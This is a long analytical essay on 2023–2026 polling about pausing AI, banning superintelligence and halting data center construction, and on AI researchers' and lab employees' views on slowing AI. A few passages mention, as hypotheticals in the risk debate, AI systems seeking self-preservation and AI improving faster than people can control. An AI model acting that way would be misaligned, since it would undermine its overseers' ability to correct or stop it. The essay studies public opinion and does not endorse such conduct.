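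In a longer analysis of its polling, the Future of Life Institute (2025) put support for an immediate pause at just under two-thirds and support for slow, heavily regulated development at nearly three-quarters. If both figures come from the same respondents, more than a third of them must have supported both, even though developers cannot pause and develop slowly at the same time. Many people seem to have endorsed whatever form of caution the pollster offered. The institute also has a stake in the result, since it campaigns for such limits. Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the institute's 64% figure, but their team includes Aguirre and another member of the institute.

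The subject became much more prominent in September 2026, when several AI researchers publicly warned of catastrophe, the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an AI bill. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written rules, and would ban superintelligent AI outright. The progressive firm Data for Progress described the plan to more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

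A Public First poll for Politico that month found much less support for a pause. In that poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. People who had voted for Trump in 2024 were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. On the left, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue.

Support drops for measures that sound permanent and general. A third September poll, by CBS News and YouGov, surveyed 2,051 adults and found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). This is consistent with the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI, because superhuman AI does not exist yet, whereas stopping AI completely would mean giving up tools that people use now and the medical discoveries that many of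 CBS's respondents hoped for.

### How the wording changes the answer

The figures here come from separate polls with different dates, samples and lists of answers, so they can suggest what influences people's views but cannot isolate the effect of a single word. The surest way to measure the effect of wording is a split-sample experiment, in which a pollster randomly gives half the respondents one version of a question and half another.

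The AI Policy Institute's 2023 work came closest to a direct comparison of wordings, by asking both a short and a more detailed version of the question on speed. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports 72% support for slowing AI under both versions, but support for speeding it up was 8% under the short version and 15% under the detailed one. The extra detail seems to have led some undecided people to choose acceleration.

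Several features of Verasight's question probably raise support for a pause. "Some experts have proposed" gives the idea authority without mentioning that other experts disagree. "Temporary" makes the pause sound like a small sacrifice. "Until stronger regulations are in place" sets an end condition that most people already want and that Congress could meet quickly, whereas proof of safety might never arrive. Respondents also read nothing about what they might lose from a pause.

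Public First gave its respondents a reason for each side. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, describes the choice as pausing because AI is already good enough or continuing because more powerful models could bring humanity significant benefits. When the question mentioned those benefits, 31% opposed a pause, nearly twice the 16% in Verasight's poll. The larger number of undecided people explains only part of the difference. Among respondents who chose a side, about 80% favored a pause in Verasight's poll, compared with about 61% in Public First's.

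The Data for Progress result complicates this, because support was almost as high as Verasight's although the bill included a permanent ban on superintelligence as well as a pause. Data for Progress surveyed likely voters rather than all adults, and it asked about a plan that was already worked out. Because the bill combined two measures, nobody can tell how many supporters wanted the pause, how many wanted the ban, and how many would have accepted either one alone.

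Another problem with polls is that some people agree with almost any statement. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports on a survey designed to reduce this problem. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI and with another opposing it. The researchers reversed the second score before averaging, so a person who agreed with everything would score near the middle on those two statements. Most of the headline polls on a pause have no such check.

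Mentioning jobs in a poll question could raise or lower support for a pause. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects, so a reminder of job losses would probably raise support. A reminder of the construction and engineering work that depends on AI investment might lower it.

### Accepting a pause at a cost

The downside of slowing AI that pollsters mention most often is losing ground to another country, usually China. In a March 2026 poll for the Napolitan News Service (2026), RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. Of those voters, 43% said limited regulation was riskier, 33% said strict rules were, and 23% were not sure.

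The cautious view still leads, but it falls well short of a majority, and it concerns regulation, which is milder than a pause. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%. This reverses the usual order, but with only a few hundred people from each party, the gap may be due to chance.

CBS News found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China but also wanted AI development to slow down. The two wishes are compatible only if China slows down as well. Taken literally, the public's position is closer to support for an international agreement than for an American pause, though probably few respondents had reasoned this through.

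Republicans care more than Democrats about the United States leading in AI. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the country to be the AI leader. Irtafax reports that nearly half of Trump's voters in the Politico poll said the country must not fall behind in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China. However, respondents rated each aim separately and did not have to choose between them.

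A few pollsters have mentioned economic costs. *Just 17% Of Americans Think AI Will Have Positive Impact* (Low, 2025), a blog post that introduces a Politico article, reports that 80% want AI regulated even if that means slower growth. Slower growth is easy to accept when nobody specifies how much slower. None of these polls mentioned a cost as large as the recession that Knaan Harpaz expects from a hardware halt, so we can infer little from the 67% in Verasight's poll about how many people would accept a halt that caused such a recession.

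### How much voters care

AI remains a minor issue for most voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues by how much voters cared about them, although half thought AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against. The low ranking is more credible because such a group would have preferred to find that voters cared a great deal about AI.

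In a Quinnipiac University poll from about the same time, nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to support a candidate who favored stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This seems to conflict with the previous result, but a question about a candidate's position on AI shows only which position people prefer. They may still choose a candidate because of prices or health care.

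A low ranking suggests that few voters would punish a government for failing to pause AI, while the companies and investors who would lose money from a pause have strong reasons to oppose one. Public opinion can still have influence, because politicians can often take a popular position on a minor issue at little risk, and a minor issue can grow quickly.

Voters also doubt that politicians would handle AI well. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI and 21% the Republican Party, while Labow reports that 39% thought neither would do a good job. In January, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. That distrust would matter even more for a hardware halt, because only governments could enforce it.

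### Opinion in other countries

Support for a pause is similar across several rich democracies. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax reports that 45.1% to 50.8% favored a pause, depending on the country, and 30.6% to 39.8% preferred to continue. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report. Digi24's figures show about half of adults favoring a pause, and fewer than half in Germany, although it described this as a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe.

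Europeans and Canadians may be more willing than Americans to let their own country fall behind in AI. Digi24 reports that majorities in several of the countries surveyed found this acceptable if it made development safer and more responsible. Most of these countries are already far behind the United States and China in building the most powerful models, so their people would be giving up less.

The small differences between countries fit an earlier pattern. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covers nine countries and finds Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States consistently more negative about AI than the five Western European countries. A much larger Pew Research Center study (2025) covered 25 countries, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States. It measured concern and excitement about AI and trust in governments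 to regulate it, but not support for slowing it.

None of these surveys shows whether people in China would support a pause. This is a serious gap, because fear of China is the most common reason Americans give for not pausing. Ipsos has asked people in China whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share who said they do rose by 9 points between 2022 and 2025. It also rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, where in 2026 close to half the public favored a pause. So growing optimism about AI products does not rule out support for a pause, in China or elsewhere.

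### Chip production

None of these pollsters asked whether governments should stop or limit the production of computer chips. The closest question, from the survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, was whether respondents agreed with "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Such a ban would not close chip factories. The paper also averages the answers with those on two other bans, on smarter-than-human AI and on sentient machines, so the combined score cannot show what people think of the data center ban alone.

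Polls about a pause are a poor substitute for the missing question about a chip ban. People who want developers to stop training powerful systems for a while might see a chip ban as a practical way to make them stop. They might also object that it would work slowly and harm other chip users as well as AI laboratories. Pollsters have asked much more often about the data centers that house the chips.

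## What the public says about halting data center construction

By autumn 2026, polls showed that most Americans opposed building an AI data center near their homes, and most also opposed building more of them anywhere in the country. These polls are the closest available measure of what the public would think of a hardware halt, but they are a rough one because most opponents object to what a data center might do to their water, power bills or neighborhood. Many would accept a data center if its owner dealt with those problems.

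### Opposition to a data center nearby

Gallup first asked about data centers in March 2026, in a telephone survey of 1,000 adults (The Washington Times, 2026). *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% opposed building one in their area to support AI, including 48% strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. Gallup worded the question to match its question about local nuclear power plants, which 53% opposed in the same survey. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

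A survey that ended the same month found much less opposition. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. When the center asked again between mid-June and mid-July, 61% opposed them and 14% supported them, according to its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

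Other pollsters who repeated a question also found opposition growing. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that opposition to local construction rose from 26% in March 2025 to 52% in December 2025 and 65% in April 2026. In Politico's tracking poll, the share opposed to a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 50% in October. Figures from early 2026 therefore understate opposition in late 2026.

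Voters in the November midterms also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). However, such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized.

### Why the polls disagree

Unlike the other polls, one found more support than opposition. Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises leading AI laboratories, surveyed 6,872 registered voters between May 10 and 20, 2026. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that 38% supported a data center near their home and 34% opposed one.

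Pollsters' results differ partly because they offer different answer choices. Gallup reported no neutral group, so people without a firm view had to pick a side or give no opinion, whereas 30% of Annenberg's respondents were neutral. A fairer comparison uses the share opposed among those who took a side. That share is 72% for Gallup (71 ÷ (71 + 27)) and 70% for Annenberg's first survey (49 ÷ (49 + 21)). The gap shrinks from 22 points to two, which could easily be chance. But the share for Milltown is 47% (34 ÷ (34 + 38)), so neutral answers cannot explain why Milltown found so little opposition.

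The table repeats the calculation for several later polls. Public First's August figures come from *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank that wants more data centers. CNBC's October figures come from *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* on the Ukrainian news site UA.News. The most recent poll is in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

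| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Location asked about | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February 17–March 20 | Their area | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Their area | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research | April 3–7 | Their local area | 65% | 25–26% | about 72% |
| Milltown Partners | May 10–20 | Near their home | 34% | 38% | 47% |
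| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | Their area | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Public First for ITIF | August 8–12 | Their community | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| CNBC | October 14–18 | Within 10 miles of home | 63% | 13% | 83% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | Their community | 57% | 35% | 62% |

Embold Research polled registered voters for the news site Heatmap from May 15 to 28, partly in the same week as Milltown's poll. More than seven in ten opposed data center construction near where they live, so timing does not explain Milltown's result.

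The choice of states does not explain Milltown's lower opposition figure either. Milltown interviewed extra voters in Texas, Georgia, North Carolina, Michigan and California. Four of those states are in the South and Midwest, where Jones reports that opposition is higher than in the East or West. If the extra interviews had any effect, they should have raised Milltown's figure.

Change Research's results also rule out two features of the wording as explanations. Asking about a site near people's homes should have increased opposition, since 73–74% of its respondents opposed construction on property near their homes, compared with 65% who opposed it in their local area. Change Research also gave some respondents questions that mentioned AI and others questions that did not, and their answers about local construction barely differed.

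How Milltown found its respondents may matter more. It used online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and Public First's online poll also found less opposition than most. But Change Research also polled online, and its result matches Gallup's telephone survey almost exactly. Embold texted voters a link, which people with strong feelings may be more likely to open, so its figures could be somewhat high.

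The text respondents read before the question could explain much of the remaining differences between polls. In June, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) introduced data centers as "needed to meet the demand driven by artificial intelligence systems". If the firm used that introduction again in November, that would help explain why 35% supported a local data center, more than in most other polls. Milltown Partners' *Behind the Backlash* advertises findings on the messages most likely to move public opinion. If voters saw favorable messages before answering, those messages would have raised support.

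Milltown's clients would benefit if opposition turned out to be shallow, which is a reason for caution. But the firm also published unwelcome results from the same poll, in which 49% favored a moratorium on new data centers and only 16% opposed one. Its 34% figure is best treated as an outlier.

### Construction anywhere in the country

Survey questions about data centers nationwide are closer to the question of a hardware halt than questions about local ones, because a halt to chip production would affect every site. Someone who opposes a data center nearby may be happy to see it built two states away.

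Many people who oppose data centers near them seem to oppose construction elsewhere too, although Jones describes the public's attitude as "not in my backyard". In April, Change Research found that 53% of voters opposed building data centers nationally, 12 points fewer than opposed building them locally. According to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), a New York Times and Siena University poll of 1,503 likely voters in early September found that 61% opposed building AI data centers "in the U.S." and 34% supported it. Trump's 2024 voters were almost evenly divided. In the ABC News poll the following month, about two-thirds opposed new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities.

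The University of Maryland, Baltimore County ran a more direct test by asking separate groups of likely voters about different locations. WMAR's *Maryland voters see higher electric bills, other downsides from data centers* reports that 78% of one group opposed new data centers anywhere in Maryland, and 77% of the other opposed one near their community. Each group had only about 400 people, and a site elsewhere in a small state may still seem nearby.

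Sixty-four percent of Vermonters would support a statewide ban on large data centers and 20% would not, although nobody is trying to build one there, according to NHPR's *Roughly two-thirds of Vermonters support a statewide ban on large data centers* (2026).

### Support for a moratorium

Support for a moratorium depends heavily on which other options the pollster offers. Heatmap reports that in May a majority of voters backed a nationwide halt to new data center construction, including 66% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 55% of Republicans. *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that 66% of Oregon voters supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers, including 51% of Republicans.

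Far fewer people choose a moratorium when they can choose rules instead. In July, Morning Consult polled 2,202 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports that 57% preferred clear rules on transparency, community input and electricity bills, while 23% preferred a halt to all new data centers. ARI is promoting such rules, and its question described them attractively but gave no reason for a moratorium. Even so, many people who support a moratorium when asked about it alone probably want somebody to restrain the industry and would be content with something less than a halt.

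Calling the measure a ban may also reduce support. In *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) report a March survey of 2,187 people in which 35% supported a national ban, 20% opposed one and 45% were not sure. They then asked those who had not supported it about a state ban, and those who supported neither about a county ban. In total, 52% supported a ban at some level.

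About 10% of the sample supported one of these bans and also supported a data center in their own county. Clark and colleagues conclude that these people did not realize a ban would prevent the local project. But some may prefer that nobody build data centers and still want the jobs nearby if companies build them anyway. In either case, answers about a ban may not reliably predict how people would react to its consequences.

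### Whether people object to AI or to the building

How well these polls reflect opinion on halting chips depends on why people oppose data centers. Those who fear AI have a reason to support a hardware halt as well, but a better cooling system could satisfy those who object to water use. Researchers disagree about why people are opposed.

Milltown found that only 8% of the people who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. Many of the others probably live near one without knowing it, since Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) estimates that 42% of adults lived within five miles of an existing or planned data center in February. Axios concluded from the 8% that few opponents live near a data center, and presented data centers as a stand-in for broader anger about AI, but the figure is weak evidence for either claim.

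People who don't live near a data center can also worry about their power bills, because customers across a wide area may have to pay for grid upgrades. NHPR notes that a data center proposed in Massachusetts could affect electric rates in Vermont. Milltown's figure suggests that few opponents are reacting to noise or traffic they have experienced themselves, but it doesn't establish whether the rest object because of AI or because of their bills.

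Public First's poll tests the role of AI better, because it asked about data centers with different uses. 42% wanted more data centers in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% were opposed. For training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% opposed, ITIF reports. AI training thus added 9 points of opposition, about a quarter of the 33%.

Change Research's experiment seems to show the opposite, since mentioning AI raised national opposition only from 51% to 55%. But the other version of its question didn't mention AI, and many people may assume any new data center is for AI. Public First named a different use, which would have corrected that assumption.

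Two university teams compared data centers with other large projects and reached opposite conclusions. At Harvard, Stephen Ansolabehere surveyed 1,000 Americans in November 2025 and scored their support for each project from 0 to 1. Data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), people judged data centers much like other industrial projects, and the expected effect on the community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

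Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but judged the whole AI industry when asked about data centers.

Timing may explain part of this disagreement, since opposition was much lower when Ansolabehere did his survey. His analysis also compared only local effects, such as pollution, jobs and electricity prices, so it could not have identified dislike of AI as a cause of opposition. People who dislike AI may have expressed this by predicting a worse quality of life.

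When people explain their opposition in their own words, most do not mention AI. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and The Washington Times reports that 14% expressed negative views of AI. In an August survey described by Talking Points Memo, 28% gave environmental reasons, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs. In the New York Times poll, 18% gave general distrust or dislike of AI as a reason, according to TechRadar.

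If Gallup's April figure also holds for the 71% who were opposed in March, about one adult in ten both opposes a local data center and mentions AI unprompted as a reason. This probably underestimates AI's influence, because an objection about water is easier to explain to an interviewer or a planning board than unease about a technology, but it is still far below the 71% who were opposed.

Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center give the best reason to doubt that views of AI are driving the rise in opposition to local data centers. Between spring and summer, local opposition rose 12 points, while the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the heaviest AI users, 29% expected a negative effect, compared with 54% of people who never used it. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center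 at nearly the same rate, 60% and 64%.

Trump's most committed supporters show a similar split. In CNBC's poll, nearly 55% of MAGA voters wanted companies to continue developing advanced AI while Congress writes rules, and 27% wanted a pause. But 40% opposed a data center within ten miles of home, while 29% supported one, UA.News reports. CNBC asked only half its sample about a nearby data center, so those last two figures come from a small number of MAGA voters.

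Dislike of AI may still have contributed to the rise in opposition to data centers, even though views of AI were stable. Some people may have disliked AI all along and only recently connected it with data centers. But worries about local harm also grew. Pew asked 8,512 adults in January how data centers affect the environment and home energy costs (Pew Research Center, *Data Centers Survey*, 2026), and asked about the same effects again in August. The share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and the share who thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%.

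Pew Research Center also found that more people call data centers bad for local jobs and tax revenue, the benefits that developers promise. Because opinion fell on every measure at once, people may have turned against data centers in general and then started to expect the worst from them. News coverage about water, electricity or the companies involved could have had that effect.

A third possible motive is distrust of those companies, which is easy to confuse with fear of AI. The think tank Third Way held an online focus group with 100 swing voters in June. Sagatelova and Becker (2026) concluded in *What's in It for Me?* that opposition had less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government. Participants expected others to get the benefits while their own communities bore the burden. A group that small cannot represent the country. Still, a hardware halt would do little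 for people with this complaint unless they also thought AI itself was dangerous.

Dislike of AI probably makes data centers less welcome than warehouses, but it is unlikely to be most opponents' main reason, and it cannot easily explain why opposition grew so fast in 2026.

### What opponents would accept

If local costs are the main problem, companies should be able to win people over by paying them, and several polls suggest they could. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of discussions on Reddit, describes the findings of earlier research as "conditional acceptance" rather than simple rejection.

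ARI reports that 58% of voters in a Morning Consult poll would let a data center project go ahead, and 24% would stop it, if the data center disclosed its electricity use, paid the full cost of the electrical infrastructure it needed and went through a public review. An October poll described in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) similarly found that AI companies could weaken support for statewide moratoriums by committing to cover related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm.

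Third Way's earlier polling was less encouraging for developers. Sagatelova and Becker report that 43% of respondents would support building data centers in their state and 41% would oppose it, even if the centers used no water and passed no electricity costs on to customers. Voters may doubt that companies would keep promises to meet those conditions, as many in the focus group did.

Researchers at the University of Virginia asked people what tax rebate would win their support for a local data center. Among those who did not already support one, the median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). The institute estimates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. The largest developers could afford that, since it is less than 2%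 of the $15 billion Google plans to spend on a single project in Missouri, according to Heatmap. People might respond differently to a real offer than to a hypothetical one.

In June, the AI Policy Institute found that 38% of respondents would ban data centers entirely and 47% would accept them if AI met safety standards. These respondents may be closer to the concerns behind a hardware halt than people who want lower bills, because money would not address a fear that AI is unsafe. But Morning Consult's respondents accepted data centers on conditions that did not mention AI safety. As with polls on a pause, many people seem to agree to whichever safeguard the pollster suggests, so the 47% may not have been worried about safety before the pollster mentioned it.

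A hardware halt would give many opponents of data centers what they want, because fewer new chips would mean fewer new data centers. A stop to all chip production would also hold back data centers that serve banking, streaming and government records, which Public First found more people support than oppose. Knaan Harpaz's version, which covers only AI accelerators for large training clusters, is closer to what the public dislikes. But most of the objections people raise are about the buildings, and companies could address many of these objections without using fewer chips.

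## What AI researchers, engineers and company leaders say

Surveys from 2023 to 2025 found that AI researchers were more hopeful about AI than the public and less willing to slow it down, which fits the common view that halting AI is unpopular among technologists. But researchers were divided over how fast AI should advance, and in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies called for slower progress. No pollster seems to have asked technologists about stopping chip production, so nobody has directly measured how unpopular a hardware halt would be among them.

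### How fast researchers want AI to advance

In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

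In the YouGov poll that same year, 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The questions were different, so the size of the gap between the public and researchers is uncertain, but wording alone probably does not explain it. Fear of losing to a competitor cannot explain it either, because the researchers were told to assume that everyone would slow down together. Only about 5% of the researchers chose "much slower", the answer closest to the effect of a hardware halt.

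That survey is now three years old, and newer ones with a question on pace are much smaller. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when people should build AGI, defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose never; "eventually, but not soon"; soon, but not as fast as possible; or as fast as possible. Most AI safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Opinion in industry was more mixed. About 36% of industry respondents preferred rapid development, but only about one respondent in six worked in industry, so that is perhaps half a dozen people. Field found little agreement within or between professional groups.

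### Optimism about AI and support for rules

Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still want governments to restrain it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, compares the views of 1,013 American AI experts with those of 5,410 American adults. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and surveyed both groups between August and October 2024.

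Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Fifteen percent of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public.

Experts and the public nearly agreed on regulation, however. Among experts, 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and about six in ten adults felt the same. More experts at universities (60%) than at private companies (39%) had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Many AI experts would therefore probably welcome stricter rules, but that is very different from wanting chip production to stop.

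Practitioners were far more pessimistic in a smaller survey. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, analyzed answers collected in 2025 from 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Among the practitioners, 46% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and 51% expected a negative effect in the future. The public was even more pessimistic, at 83% and 77%.

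These practitioners were less optimistic than Pew's experts, but the samples are hard to compare. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and their respondents were mostly outside the United States. Still, some respondents think AI is harmful and keep working on it. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of them stay in the field to steer it in a better direction.

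### Bans on one kind of AI

Researchers have also given their opinion on outright bans, but only bans on AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive the world and feel things such as pleasure and pain. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about this kind of AI (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

Two-thirds of the researchers opposed a government ban on such systems. The public was divided, with 31% in favor and 41% against. The public was also more willing than the researchers for governments to discourage developing such AI. 41% of the public thought developers should never choose to build it, compared with 17% of researchers.

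Most of the researchers (68%) thought developers should put safeguards in place now. They were almost evenly split on immediate regulation, with 41% in favor and 40% against.

These answers suggest that AI researchers are more reluctant than the public to prohibit a line of technology, but they tell us little about limits on hardware. The typical researcher put the chance that AI that can feel already existed at 1%, so respondents were judging a hypothetical product. Someone might reasonably allow such AI and still want to ban AI that people can't control, or the other way round. Dreksler and colleagues also gave each person seven randomly chosen statements out of 14 on governance and risk, so only about half of each sample answered each statement.

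### What researchers know about AI safety

Many AI experts know little about the ideas behind proposals to halt or slow AI. Field asked experts about "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. A similar argument led Berglas to propose a limit on hardware. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. By contrast, nearly all of them knew logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

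People who knew more about safety research tended to be more worried. "Scalable oversight" is a term for ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew the term well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

Field concluded that some skepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research, not disagreement with it. That may be true, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one explains about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so their concern could just as easily have come first.

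The survey included an experiment that might have helped settle this. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts to read, including one from Joy's 2000 essay, and measured their views before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

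In the survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

### Who answers these surveys

The results of all these surveys depend on who chose to reply. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% answered, which is normal for surveys of AI experts. If the people who worry most about AI were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate concern among AI experts. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers from an AI safety fellowship program that funded the study.

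Pollsters usually give more weight to groups that are underrepresented in their sample. McClain and colleagues could not do this for their experts, because nobody has reliable figures on who makes up the profession. Among their experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, so a different mix of men and women would have changed the overall result.

Self-selection can distort a survey even when most people respond. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's book with Yudkowsky. About 70% of the roughly 180 attendees completed the first questionnaire, a far higher response rate than Field's. Before the talk, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at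 about 50%, compared with a median of 5% among researchers in the 2023 survey.

Kestin and Soares think the audience's self-selection probably explains part of this difference, along with two years of AI progress between the surveys and a change in the question. People who aren't worried about AI rarely go to hear an argument that it will kill everyone. Self-selection probably also affects a survey on AI risk that invites researchers by email, but less strongly.

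### Engineers outside AI research

Most technologists don't work in AI research, and much less is known about their views. Nobody seems to have surveyed software engineers or chip designers on how fast AI should advance.

About 30% of the public group in Loakman and Lin's survey, or some 60 people, worked in technology but not in AI. The survey found no statistically significant difference between their views and those of the rest of the public, though with so few people it could have missed a moderate difference. If the result holds more widely, programmers and other engineers may be closer in their views to the public than to AI researchers, and the claim that technologists oppose slowing AI would apply mainly to people who build it.

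### The employee letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

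Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted help building the tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary." They did not request an immediate slowdown, so a person could sign the letter without thinking that AI was moving too fast.

The letter was remarkable for the seniority of its signatories, who included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. In 2023, by contrast, the heads of the three leading laboratories declined to sign the call for a six-month pause.

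The number of signatures is less impressive when compared with the size of the companies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count from the day the letter appeared:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
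| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, since the totals count every employee, including lawyers and sales staff. Many people who agreed with the letter may not have seen it in time or may avoid petitions. The list kept growing, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). If some of them feared trouble at work, others may have stayed off the list for the same reason. Even so, the petition does not show what the other 96% think.

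The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought having no plan for one would be negligent. A colleague who goes by viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, thought the world had to slow down together to survive. Micah Carroll, who works there on the risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions, wrote that people might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Only Gao's and Carroll's positions are close to what proponents of a hardware halt want.

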